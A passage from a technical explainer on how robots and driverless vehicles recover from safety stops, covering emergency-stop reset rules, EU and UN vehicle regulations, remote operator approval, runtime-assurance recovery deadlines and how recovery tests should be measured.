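All four must hold together throughout the hold time, and "unknown" counts as a failure. What the robot should do next depends on which row fails. If the pose is uncertain, the robot can creep to another label. If the plastic film is still across the aisle, the robot may pass on state and pose but fail on competence and cause, so it should find another route or call for help. If a person stepped out in front of the robot and no sensor has detected that person leaving, only the last row fails, and the robot should stay where it is.

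## Who may authorise a restart: machine standards, vehicle law and remote staff

Once the re-entry criteria are met, the robot's software or a person must still authorise the restart. Machine standards and vehicle laws assign that decision mainly according to what caused the stop.

### Resetting an emergency stop

On factory machines, resetting an emergency stop and starting the machine are separate actions. Under the 2006 edition of ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, the stop stays in force until a person resets it by hand where it was triggered, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. The reset permits a restart but must not cause one. A newer edition appeared in 2015, and the 2025 European amendment to IEC 60204-1 still refers to ISO 13850 for emergency-stop principles, according to iTeh Standards' *EN 60204-1:2018/A1:2025* (2025).

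Suppose a worker presses a warehouse robot's emergency stop button because a colleague's sleeve has caught on the load. The button latches, and the robot ignores every command from the fleet software. Once the colleague is free, the worker releases the button. The worker is still within arm's reach of the robot and may be in front of it, so the robot could hit the worker if it drove off immediately. Requiring a separate start command gives the worker time to step back.

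The robot's software could not have made this decision, because a laser scanner gives much the same readings for a person with a caught sleeve as for a person standing beside the robot. Whoever pressed the button had information the robot lacked, so a person also has to judge when the danger is over.

Remote staff cannot clear the stop from a desk, because it must be reset where somebody triggered it. This rule works well for a button on the robot itself, but less well for a wall button that stops every robot in the building, because the person at the wall may be able to see only one aisle. After a wall-button reset, each robot should still have to meet its own re-entry criteria.

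The 2025 amendment also emphasises risk assessment for sound and light warnings before a machine starts. If the robot beeps for 2 s before it moves, a person walking at 1.6 m/s can get 3.2 m away, but someone kneeling at a bottom shelf may not get up in time. A warning therefore cannot replace a check that the space is clear.

### When a driverless truck may restart by itself

A warehouse robot stops for people many times a day and would be nearly useless if someone had to reset it manually each time. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, therefore allows automatic restarts under some conditions. The 2023 edition covers autonomous mobile robots and automated guided vehicles, according to ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023).

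The testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) reproduces part of a table from the 2020 edition. The table classifies places by how much clearance the truck has and whether its person detection is active. For each combination, it gives the truck's maximum speed and shows whether automatic restart is allowed, whether people need a stop control within 600 mm, and whether the floor needs markings or extra warnings. The same truck may therefore be allowed to restart automatically in one part of a building but not in another.

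The person detection in this table must reach performance level d, the second highest of the five reliability grades in ISO 13849-1. At this level, a safety function has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A fleet of fifty robots running day and night accumulates 438,000 hours a year, so at a rate just below the limit, it would have one such failure about every 2.3 years. The failure would injure someone only if they were in the robot's way at the time.

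This grade measures how reliably the detection function works, not how much of the surroundings it covers, so a scanner that never fails will still miss a person lying below its beam. Automatic restart is easiest to justify when the sensor that detected the person can also confirm that the person has left.

### Leaving the minimal risk condition in Europe

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the requirements for approving the automated driving systems of driverless vehicles. If such a system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a standstill in the safest possible place. The system aims to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. Once stopped, the vehicle is in the minimal risk condition.

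It may leave that condition only after confirmation that the cause or causes of the manoeuvre are no longer present. The confirmation must come from self-checks by the driving system "or/and" from an operator, on board or remote, if the design includes one. A manufacturer can therefore rely on software alone, on an operator alone or on both.

After an accident, likewise, the driving system must not resume normal operation until its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed the "safe operational state" of the vehicle. The regulation does not require an operator's approval. The French transport ministry's summary, *Règlement européen pour l’homologation des véhicules équipés de systèmes de conduite automatisée* (2022), describes operator validation as compulsory after an accident, but it has no legal force. The regulation also provides for vehicles that drive off again automatically,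 which must switch off their hazard lights automatically too.

Vehicle law allows a car that has hit something to restart based on its own checks, whereas ISO 13850 requires a factory robot to wait for a person after someone presses its emergency stop. One argument for the difference is that a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash.

The first confirmation concerns the cause of the stop, and the second concerns the condition of the vehicle. After an accident both should apply, because the vehicle must also aim to reach the minimal risk condition. The regulation does not define "safe operational state", so a vehicle could pass a narrow self-check of its brakes, steering and sensors while a person is trapped underneath, as in the San Francisco robotaxi collision of 2023. The regulation also sets no hold time, so in principle a single good reading could be enough.

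Another provision makes the rule on leaving the minimal risk condition harder to interpret. After the manoeuvre, an operator may ask the driving system to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever performance remains. This would get a car with a failed sensor out of a live lane, but the sensor that caused the stop would still be broken. The sensible reading is that the short move completes the stop and does not count as leaving the minimal risk condition, but the regulation does not state this. Even a slow move to the kerb can be dangerous after a collision.

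Investigators may also have difficulty reconstructing an automatic restart. The driving system must record when it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, when the vehicle reaches the minimal risk condition, and every request to or input from a remote operator, but not when the vehicle leaves that condition. The log therefore includes an operator's approval of a restart, with a time accurate to one second. If the software resumed without re-initialising, the required entries may not show when or why. A manufacturer could easily add this information by recording the result of each re-entry criterion.

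### Brief errors and real damage in automated parking

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at up to 30 km/h. An EU scheme for driverless vehicles had limited each type to 1,500 registrations a year, and the new rules prepare for lifting that limit for parking systems. They treat three kinds of interruption differently.

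| Event | Response | How the car can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something blocks the path | The car stops | Automatically, once the path is free |
| A brief localisation error makes the car appear to leave its permitted area | No minimal risk condition needed | At once, after confirmation that it is inside the area |
| The system recognises damage or misuse | The car goes directly to the minimal risk condition | A driver may switch to manual mode and drive it away |

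Two other provisions make an automatic restart difficult for parking systems, although the last row does not rule one out and the general rule about self-checks still applies. The parking system stays active only until the car reaches the minimal risk condition, and in normal use it can be activated only in a parking space or at a designated handover point. A damaged car stopped halfway up a ramp will therefore probably need a driver. For cars with both driving modes, the main regulation also allows a change of mode only at a standstill.

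The rule on localisation errors resembles an earlier request from DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association. It argued that some departures from the permitted conditions, such as a temporary loss of lane markings, should not immediately trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre, because needless stops would annoy customers. In a car park, a car that halts on a ramp over a momentary error also blocks everyone behind it.

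However, the rule does not limit how long the error may last or specify what evidence confirms the car's position. At 30 km/h, a car covers about 17 m in 2 s. For example, a parking system may be permitted to operate on the second floor of a car park but not on the third, which looks the same. If the pose estimate jumps from the second floor to the third and back, the third-floor reading was probably wrong. But if the car has really driven up to the third floor, a false match could place it back on the second, and the software would let it continue. A floor sign or a count of the ramps the car has driven up would distinguish the two cases.

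Before approval, the parking system must also pass tests that resemble a re-entry. In one test, testers place the "smallest relevant object" around a parked car, which must not set off, and then remove the object. In another, they place the object in the path of a moving car, which must stop and then continue once the path is free. The manufacturer specifies the object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. A car that passes with a dummy of a standing child may still fail to detect a child lying on the ground.

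### The unfinished UN and US rules

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. They include draft UN Regulation 185, which the United Nations (2026) sent to the countries concerned on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

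The draft relies less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained this approach in minutes quoted in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Manufacturers can therefore choose different re-entry criteria, as long as each can justify its choice to the approval authority.

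The UN texts call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". According to proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. Under the guidance, the vehicle is expected to be stationary with the parking brake on, and it could be in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. Moving the vehicle again is far more urgent if it has stopped in its lane than if it is in a parking space.

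A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies open questions about a vehicle's obligations after it has reached the condition and about whether the automated driving feature should then switch off. Whether it switches off would largely decide who can authorise a restart. If it does, somebody may have to activate it again, in which case the stop latches. If the feature stays on, the software could resume by itself.

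The draft is also vague about remote staff. It refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. A second British paper explains that remote termination disables the automated driving feature until somebody lifts the order, so it is a form of remote latching. The paper distinguishes this from fleet management, where staff observe vehicles, remote assistance, where they provide information while the system drives, and remote driving. It also suggests possible new requirements for what a vehicle should do when expected remote support does not arrive.

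The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, is updating its guidance on automated driving. It began a consultation on 31 July 2026 that will last at least a year. Possible chapters include remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The guidance will be voluntary, and states set their own conditions for driverless vehicles on their roads.

### What a remote operator sees and approves

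Under the EU regulation, a remote operator may do the same things as an operator on board, provided it is safe to do so. While the vehicle is stationary, the operator can confirm a manoeuvre that the driving system has proposed. A restart with remote approval could work like this:

1. The vehicle stays where it is and sends the operator a proposed manoeuvre with the reason for the stop.
2. The operator looks at the camera images and approves or refuses the manoeuvre.
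3. The driving system checks the approved manoeuvre against its latest sensor data.
4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre if it passes the check. Otherwise it stays where it is.

The third step is necessary because the operator's information is always slightly old. If 5 s pass between the image and the approval, a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s has moved 8 m. An approval should therefore expire after a few seconds and cover only one manoeuvre. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding paper on remote staff, distinguishes an instruction from a direct command. Under an instruction, the driving system must keep people safe and remains responsible for carrying out the manoeuvre.

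If a design relies on remote operators, the EU regulation requires cameras that show the inside of the vehicle and its surroundings well enough for the operators to assess the situation. The regulation does not mention the space under the vehicle. Passengers must be able to call the operator over an audio and video link, and they can report things the cameras missed, such as a bump they felt or a child they saw run behind the car.

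French law requires remote operators to have official authorisation and a driving licence for the type of vehicle they supervise. A separate supervisor checks that they follow the procedures. The French definition of a minimal risk manoeuvre also covers cases where the driving system requests approval for a manoeuvre and does not receive it, so the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop. This is a good default for any robot, because a lost connection or an absent operator then has the same effect as a refusal.

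### What a remote operator can get wrong

*Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024), from Australia's National Transport Commission, points out that remote operation can introduce its own risks. According to the French ministry's paper, the EU regulation requires an assessment that covers remote operators' errors and misunderstandings, as well as a lost connection. The test scenarios should include an absent operator.

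An operator can approve a restart while misunderstanding which path the car will take. Suppose a car has stopped at roadworks and sends a request to continue. The operator sees an empty lane on the left and approves, but the car's planned path goes through a gap between the cones on the right. Drawing the planned path over the camera image would prevent this mistake.

It is harder to prevent the operator and the software from relying on each other's checks. The operator may assume that the driving system has checked the space around the car, while the software treats the operator's approval as evidence that the space is clear. In that case, neither has checked the blind spots. The restart request should therefore show which areas the sensors have not covered since the stop, and an approval should not change their status from "unknown" to "clear".

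Operators also have little chance to practise refusing. If one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe and an operator handles 20 an hour, an unsafe one comes up about once every 50 hours. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time, so a high rate of correct approvals does not show that operators check carefully.

Supervisors can measure how well operators check restart requests by mixing in staged ones that contain known hazards and are not connected to a real vehicle. An operator who refuses 20 out of 20 staged requests could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the operator would have to refuse about 300 in a row.

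### Why approval is different from remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the vehicle from a distance. Under the EU regulation, the driving system does both, and the remote operator may not drive. Similarly, proposed UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes remote intervention as support for tactical decisions while the system keeps performing the entire driving task.

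Delay matters much more when a remote person drives the car than when they only approve a restart. Suppose it takes 1.5 s for the video to arrive, the person to react and the brake command to reach the car. At 30 km/h, with braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 21 m to stop. With an onboard reaction delay of 0.3 s, it needs only 11 m. A 1.5 s delay in approving a restart only keeps a stationary car waiting, and once the car moves, it brakes with its own shorter delay.

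If the driving system has failed, however, it cannot carry out the manoeuvre even with approval. The EU regulation then lets a person drive the vehicle manually at up to 6 km/h, either from inside or with a remote control from no more than 10 m away. The person must have the vehicle in direct sight. At 6 km/h, the vehicle stops within 2.9 m even with a total delay of 1.5 s. Someone standing nearby can also walk around the vehicle and look underneath before moving it.

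### When a person should decide

The case for human approval depends on how often a person notices a hazard that the software has missed. Suppose the software misses a hazard and proposes a restart once in 1,000 stops. An operator who catches 90% of these hazards reduces the rate of unsafe restarts to one in 10,000 stops. But if half of the hazards are out of the cameras' view, the operator can catch only 90% of the other half, and the rate falls only to about one in 1,800.

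If each approval takes 2 minutes, 1,000 approvals take 33 hours of staff time and prevent 0.9 unsafe restarts in the first case and 0.45 in the second. That is a reasonable use of time if an unsafe restart could kill someone, but it is hard to justify for a warehouse robot that would only creep forward and could stop again almost at once. Unnecessary requests also make operators less attentive to important ones, so requiring approval after every stop could make the serious cases less safe.

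Automatic re-entry is the better choice when the cause of a stop is known, a reliable sensor can confirm that the cause has gone, and the robot's first movement is slow enough for it to stop safely. Examples include a stop for a pedestrian who has since left the aisle in full view of the scanner, or for a brief pose error that the robot has corrected using a rack label.

A remote operator is more useful when the robot cannot interpret what it senses. For example, the operator can recognise plastic film across an aisle and send somebody to take it down. However, the operator should not be able to override a failed competence check on the learned controller.

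After a collision, or when a person near the robot is unaccounted for, someone at the scene should decide whether the robot can restart. A remote operator who uses the robot's cameras has the same blind spots as the robot. EU law does not require anyone to look under a driverless car before it moves again, but the company that runs the fleet can require this check before every restart after a collision.

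## How long recovery takes and what the delay costs

A robot's recovery time is the sum of several stages, and waiting for a person can take longer than all the other stages combined. The table adds up these stages for the warehouse robot, which brakes from 2 m/s, takes one scan, plans, creeps half a metre to a rack label, and then must meet its re-entry criteria for a hold time of 1 s. The first row starts at the event that causes the alarm, slightly before the alarm.

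| Stage | Warehouse robot | Measured on other robots |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and halt | 1.3 s | Humanoid after a lost connection: 0.5–1.3 s |
| Sensing and re-localisation | 1.0 s | Perseverance: about 32 min |
| Planning | 0.6 s | Robot arm with learned ranking: median 0.59 s |
| First cautious movement | 1.9 s | Not measured separately |
| Hold time | 1.3 s on average | Four-legged robot with an arm: 0.3–1.0 s required |
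| Wait for a person, if needed | 120 s | Perseverance with mapping experts: a day or more |

The robot resumes work 6.1 s after a stop if it doesn't need a person's help. If 5% of its stops also need a remote operator who takes two minutes, the average rises to 12.1 s, half of which is spent waiting for operators. Reducing the share of stops that need an operator from 5% to 4% would save an average of 1.2 s per stop, while halving the planning time would save 0.3 s.

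Replanning can be slow when the planner is a large learned model. Zhong and colleagues cite V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans by predicting the results of possible actions and takes 16 s per step. A comparable system that generates video takes about four minutes per step. A three-step plan would therefore take 48 s with V-JEPA 2-AC and about 12 minutes with the video-generating system.

Detection can also take longer than all the recovery steps that follow. If the robot's pose estimate slips by one bay and the next distinctive feature is 20 m away, a robot moving at 2 m/s drives for 10 s before the monitor has any evidence of the error. The robot is in danger throughout those 10 s, although they do not count as recovery time.

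A recovery without a halt can be short. In three test runs of the delivery robot built by Jäger and colleagues, the safe controllers took over three times in total, for 1.05 s at most. The robot stayed within 1 m of its path.

### The deadline for safety and the return to work

The deadline for reaching safety is separate from the time until work resumes. If the warehouse robot stops too late, it hits something, and a quick return to work does not make up for that. The operator can weigh the delay before work resumes against other costs. An average recovery time of 12.1 s does not show whether the robot always stopped in time, so test reports should give both the stopping time and the recovery time.

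The software must track how much longer the robot is guaranteed to stay safe, as well as whether it is safe now. Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, gives the example of a car whose current plan is guaranteed safe for only another 19 ms, when a new plan takes 20 ms to compute and check. A monitor that reports only "safe" or "unsafe" would report "safe", even though the new plan would come too late.

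Malik's method converts a safety margin in space into one in time. Let h be the current margin, h_min the smallest acceptable one, and α(s) the fastest rate at which the margin can shrink when it equals s. The guaranteed remaining time is

Φ = ∫ ds/α(s), from s = h_min to s = h.

If the warehouse robot is 1.6 m from the edge of its safe set and that margin shrinks by at most 2 m/s, the robot has at least 0.8 s before it leaves the set. Engineers derive the formula before the robot runs, so the onboard computer does not have to simulate the robot's motion. In a simulated braking test, the check needed about one-sixtieth as much computation as a method that does simulate it.

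Let L be the longest time the software needs to compute, send, check and apply a new plan, and let Δ be the interval between its checks of the remaining time. The software starts replanning when the remaining time falls to L + 2Δ and switches to the safe controller when it falls to Δ. With L = 0.6 s and Δ = 0.1 s, the threshold for replanning is 0.8 s. The software may detect this up to 0.1 s late, with just over 0.7 s left. If replanning then takes the full 0.6 s, the new plan is ready with just over 0.1 s left.

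Malik also gives each plan a maximum age, separate from the physical deadline. If a plan exceeds that age but the robot still has enough guaranteed time, the software replaces the plan while the robot keeps moving. The safe controller takes over only if there is too little time to compute a replacement, so an old plan alone does not cause a stop.

The proof assumes that the safe controller takes over instantly. SOTER's simulated drone crashed when the computer ran its safe controller too late, so designers must include that delay in the time budget. Malik's algorithm also never returns control to the learned controller once the safe controller has taken over.

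### Proving that a recovery ends in time

SOTER requires the safe controller to reach the re-entry set in finite time but sets no limit on that time. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) adds a limit. It sorts situations into four levels of risk: "safer", "safe", "unsafe" and "bad". The learned controller drives while the situation is "safer", and the safe controller takes over when it drops to "safe". A system has time-bounded recoverability if it is always back at "safer" a fixed number of ticks after the takeover and never passes through "bad", even between ticks. A tick is one run of the switching rule.

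One of their examples is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at speed v, with a maximum braking deceleration b. Each level begins at a distance of

v²/(2b) + g·v

from the crossing, where g is 3 s for "safer", 2 s for "safe" and 1 s for "unsafe". At 10 m/s, with b = 8 m/s², the car needs 6.25 m to stop. The situation is safer at 36.25 m or more, safe down to 26.25 m and unsafe down to 16.25 m.

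The rule ran once per tick, every 0.1 s. The group's software proved that the car always recovers within five ticks, but not within four. A short calculation for the fastest case gives a consistent result. Under full braking, the car's stopping distance shrinks at the same rate as its distance to the crossing, so only the g·v part matters. At the lower edge of "safe", the car has 2v to spare. After braking for a time t, it needs 3(v − bt) to count as safer again. Setting the two equal gives t = v/(3b), or 0.42 s, which is between four and five ticks.

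Waiting for a much lower level of risk before returning to the learned controller prevents rapid switching but makes recovery take longer. When Nigam and Talcott raised g for "safer" from 3 to 5 s, five ticks were no longer enough. By the same calculation, the car would need 0.75 s, or eight ticks. Too short a time limit would require the car to brake harder than it can, while too long a limit may leave it at a raised risk for longer than necessary.

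The switching rule checks the situation only at each tick, so it can miss what happens in between. A car at a steady 10 m/s crosses the 10 m of "safe" in one second. A rule that runs every 0.1 s checks it about ten times on the way. One that runs every 2 s could miss that level completely and next find the car in "unsafe". Nigam and Talcott define three conditions for a short enough interval, from the strictest to the weakest:

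1. The level changes at most once between two ticks.
2. If two successive ticks show different levels, the system was at one of those two in between. If they show the same level, it strayed by at most one level.
3. If two successive ticks both show "safe" or "safer", the situation was never bad in between.

Each condition implies the ones below it. If any of them holds and the system cannot jump past "safe" between two ticks, a proof that every possible single recovery ends in time without passing through "bad" also covers any number of recoveries in a row.

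The software also found an error in the first set of definitions. A car moving very slowly about half a metre from the crossing could fail to recover, because g·v is then almost zero and the four levels merge. The pair therefore also counted any situation as safer if the car was very slow or very far away. With this change, the car still recovered in time when its measurement of the distance to the pedestrian was off by up to 12.5%, but not when the error could reach 33%.

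Proofs for a car following another vehicle were harder. With levels based on an established formula for safe following distances, the software proved recovery within two ticks if the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 2 m/s². For braking at up to 5 m/s², the proof needed a safe controller that always applies the emergency brake. The guarantee was still incomplete because the software could not prove within an hour that the interval between ticks was short enough.

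### Recovery deadlines under attack

Security researchers have studied recovery deadlines because false sensor data can steer a machine towards harm before anyone notices. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 30 papers on the subject in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* and found far more research on detecting attacks than on recovering from them.

*Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) defines the safety deadline as the time after which the system may reach an unsafe state. The deadline depends on the system's state when the attack happens, so the software has to calculate it during operation, from all the states the system could reach. The software cannot use the attacked sensor, so it starts from the last trusted data and uses a model to estimate how the state has changed since.

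Suppose an attacker falsifies the warehouse robot's position data while it drives at 2 m/s towards a wall. The last trusted position was 3 m from the wall, and the robot needs 1 m to stop. If the alarm comes 0.5 s later, the robot is 2 m from the wall and the brakes must act within another 0.5 s. If the alarm comes after 1 s, the robot has only its braking distance left, and any further delay means a collision.

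Earlier work assumed that recovery commands start as soon as the alarm sounds. This method allows for the time needed to compute them. It steers the system into a set of target states before the deadline, then keeps it there for a limited period. Researchers tested it in 15 simulated scenarios, combining five kinds of machine with three kinds of attack.

The time available for recovery can also determine how sensitive the monitor should be. In *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xu, Chen and colleagues calculate how many more time steps can pass before the system is no longer able to recover. They then set the alarm threshold as high as possible while keeping a required number of those steps in reserve. A robot in an empty hall can therefore avoid false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but near a wall it reacts to a smaller discrepancy. The method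 applies only to systems with linear dynamics, so most robots would need an approximation.

*A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which attackers hit three connected subsystems at once. Two recovered in 0.0116 s, but the third took 0.140 s, about twelve times as long. As a result, the average temperature fell below its safety limit. When recovery times were short enough to meet the method's condition, the system stayed safe.

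Even then, the system took up to 3 s after the normal controllers resumed to regain its original margin. The guarantee covers a second round of attacks only if the attacks begin after the margin is restored. A robot that has just resumed work may likewise have less room for error than before the alarm, which would make a second alarm soon afterwards more dangerous than the first.

It can also be hard to tell when an attack is over. *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) does not determine this, so it keeps the recovery mode on for a fixed interval after each alarm. This is simple, but it makes recovery from a brief attack longer than necessary. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) guarantees recovery within a set time, but only after a single temporary fault. The guarantee would not cover a robot whose camera fails while it is recovering from a wheel slip.

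### Giving a learned controller time to recover

A safe mode that latches at the first breach of a limit can stop a recovery that was about to succeed. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes this problem for a spacecraft whose learned controller adapts to faults in its actuators, the devices that move or turn the craft. If an actuator starts pushing in the wrong direction, the controller's first correction makes the error larger. The craft may then cross a limit and latch into safe mode before the controller has identified the fault and reversed its commands.

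In simulation, the controller recovered from 97.8% of the faults that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4% of those that changed its strength. A conventional controller that did not allow for faults recovered from none of them. The best conventional adaptive method recovered from 55% of the strength faults.

Shojaei therefore combined the safe mode with a recovery deadline and a rule that accounts for the controller's adaptation. With these changes, the controller stayed "94.5% autonomous" and the system still caught the cases where it did not recover.

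The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, which calibrates a limit on data that engineers have kept separate from the training data. In its basic form, they record how long the controller takes to recover in n runs, sort the times from shortest to longest, and use the time at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the share of recoveries that may exceed the deadline and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, the deadline is the 95th shortest time. A new recovery is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it meets the deadline with a probability of at least 95%. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs.

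A run that never recovers counts as infinitely long. If 5.6% of runs fail, as they did when the fault changed an actuator's strength, a 95% deadline based on many such runs would be infinite and the safe mode would never take over. To get a finite deadline, engineers can accept a larger α, so that the deadline covers less than 95% of runs, or calibrate only on runs that recovered. A deadline calibrated only on those runs limits how often the safe mode interrupts a controller that would have recovered, but it does not predict whether the controller will recover.

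The 95% guarantee also holds only if new faults resemble those in the calibration runs. Outside the range of faults used in training, a retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered in only 57% to 67% of cases. Even within that range, 95% is an average over all runs. For example, a robot could meet its deadline in 99% of runs on dry floors and 60% of runs on oily ones, and its overall rate would still be 95.1% if one run in ten were on oil.

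A percentage also doesn't measure how bad the misses are. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) points out that standard adaptive conformal methods track whether a violation has occurred, but not its severity. Brushing a cardboard box and hitting a person would each count as one violation.

The deadline does not limit what the robot does while the learned controller is trying to recover. A system with such a deadline therefore needs a backstop, a second limit at which the safe controller takes over even if time remains. For the warehouse robot, the first limit could be 0.2 m from the middle of the aisle, which the learned controller may exceed for a few seconds, and the backstop would be the edge of the safe set. The backstop also needs stronger evidence than a percentage from past runs. In Shojaei's system, the safety component enforces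 nine formal rules, and a program that checks logical models verified that the component's method of predicting violations is sound.

### How long to wait before restarting

Once the robot is in a safe state, it can restart quickly or wait for more evidence that restarting is safe. A simple model shows the trade-off. Let T be the extra waiting time, λ the harm that each second of waiting causes, and L the harm from a restart that goes wrong. The risk of a bad restart is p at first and falls at rate k as the robot gathers evidence. The expected harm is

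λT + L·p·e^(−kT).

The first term grows with time and the second shrinks. The total is lowest when one more second of waiting costs exactly as much as it saves, which means λ = L·p·k·e^(−kT). Solving for T gives the best waiting time:

T* = (1/k) · ln(L·p·k/λ).

If L·p·k is no larger than λ, waiting costs more than it saves from the start, and T* is zero.

Suppose L = 1, p = 0.2 and k = 0.1 per second. With λ = 0.0005, a wrong restart is as bad as blocking the aisle for 2,000 s, and the robot should wait 37 s, which leaves a risk of 0.5%. In a busier aisle where λ = 0.005, it should wait only 14 s and accept a risk of 5%. These numbers are invented, but the best waiting time is not very sensitive to them. If a designer's estimate of λ is wrong by a factor of two, T* changes by only 7 s.

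The rate k has a less obvious effect. The table keeps λ at 0.0005.

| k (per second) | Best waiting time | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 s | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 37 s | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 139 s | 5% |
| 0.001 | 0 s | 20% |

The more slowly a robot learns, the longer it has to wait for enough evidence, but if it learns too slowly, the evidence is not worth the delay. The model compares only waiting and restarting, so the last row does not mean that the robot should restart at once with a 20% risk of harm. Using another sensor or calling a person would be better in this case.

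Waiting reduces the risk only if the robot gains new information, and it gains none about its sensors' blind spots. If the blind spots cause a constant risk q, the total risk is q + (p − q)·e^(−kT). With q = 0.05, λ = 0.0005 and the other values as before, the best waiting time is 34 s, almost the same as without the blind spots, but the remaining risk is 5.5% instead of 0.5%. If someone at the scene could remove that risk completely, it would be worth waiting up to another 110 s for them.

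The harm from waiting can also change, for example when a fire engine comes up behind a stopped car, so the robot should recalculate its waiting time when this happens. The model also adds together harm to different people. Delays affect those who need the aisle, while a bad restart may injure someone who gains nothing from a faster recovery. Designers may therefore decide to give injuries more weight or set a maximum risk that applies however long the delay.

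### Measuring recoveries

A low number of collisions per recovery can be misleading, because a robot with many false alarms also has many easy recoveries. Suppose one robot raises an alarm once an hour and has one collision per 1,000 recoveries. A second robot raises four alarms an hour and has one collision per 2,000 recoveries. The second has half as many collisions per recovery, but it has one every 500 hours, while the first has one every 1,000 hours. Test reports therefore need to include alarms per hour as well as collisions per recovery.

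Neither figure includes collisions that happen without an alarm. Zhong and colleagues' main safety statistic is the share of collisions that their predictor misses, which fell from 21% to 14% in their simulation.

Repeat alarms show whether a recovery solved the problem. If the same problem triggers another alarm with probability r each time the learned controller resumes, the robot needs 1/(1 − r) recoveries per problem on average. That is 1.4 recoveries at r = 30% and five at r = 80%. If each recovery takes 6 s, five take 30 s.

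The results also need to include recoveries that were unfinished when the test stopped. If four recoveries take 4, 5, 6 and 7 s and a fifth is unfinished after 60 s, leaving out the fifth gives an average of 5.5 s, but the average of all five is at least 16.4 s.

The result of a recovery test also depends on when the tester stops timing. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) compares simulated controllers that start outside the safe set. One that ignored errors in its model entered the safe set after 0.707 s but left again, and after 5 s it was further outside than at the start. Another, which corrected its model as it went and kept a safety margin, entered after 0.528 s and stayed. A test that ended at the first entry would have counted both as recoveries, while one that required a hold time inside the safe set would have distinguished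 them.

The proven upper limit on the second controller's recovery time was 2.324 s, more than four times the actual time. Such a limit is useful for checking a safety deadline but is a poor estimate of how long recovery usually takes.

Some changes only delay a failure. In *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026), softening a simulated drone's tilt limit extended its flight from 3.36 s to 6.44 s before it failed, so a five-second test would have counted the second flight as a success.

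Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, make the same point about humanoids. They pushed simulated robots during recorded movements and trained corrections that lasted about 0.4 s. A robot can stay upright until a short test ends but never catch up with the movement it should be following. They therefore required one of their two robots to complete the whole movement, which lasted 18.75 s in the first case, with only a small error over the last 3 s.

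This standard is strict. Even without a push, the controller met it on only 10 of 115 recorded movements (9%). The study does not report how many of the 115 would have passed a short test of staying upright, so it is unknown how much such a test would overstate the controller's performance. The second robot only had to stay upright until the end, so its results are weaker evidence of recovery.

Across both robots, the corrections added 62 recoveries in 192 test pushes and lost none of the original controller's successes. However, each set of 48 pushes consisted of small variations on two pushes that Li and colleagues had already found difficult, so they do not treat the pushes as independent trials. They give more weight to two complete repetitions of the training on the second robot, which raised successes from 25 to 29 and from 25 to 30 out of 48. In both repetitions, only the first of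 two planned updates succeeded.

The independence of trials matters most when a test finds no failures. A robot that completes 300 independent recoveries without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such recoveries. If the 300 are ten situations, each repeated 30 times with little change, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, which can only rule out failure rates above 26%. Testers should therefore vary the cause of the alarm, the place, the load and the people nearby before they repeat the same stop. They should also trigger some faults during a recovery, because several of the guarantees hold only if there is one fault at a time.

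Every change to the recovery software can also break recoveries that used to work. Li and colleagues prevented this by not applying new corrections in states where the controller had already succeeded. When they removed this restriction, the robots recovered from 33 more of the test pushes but failed eight movements they had previously completed. Because a higher total can hide new failures like these, testers need to rerun the previously successful tests after each update.

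## Robotaxis that moved too soon or stayed stopped too long

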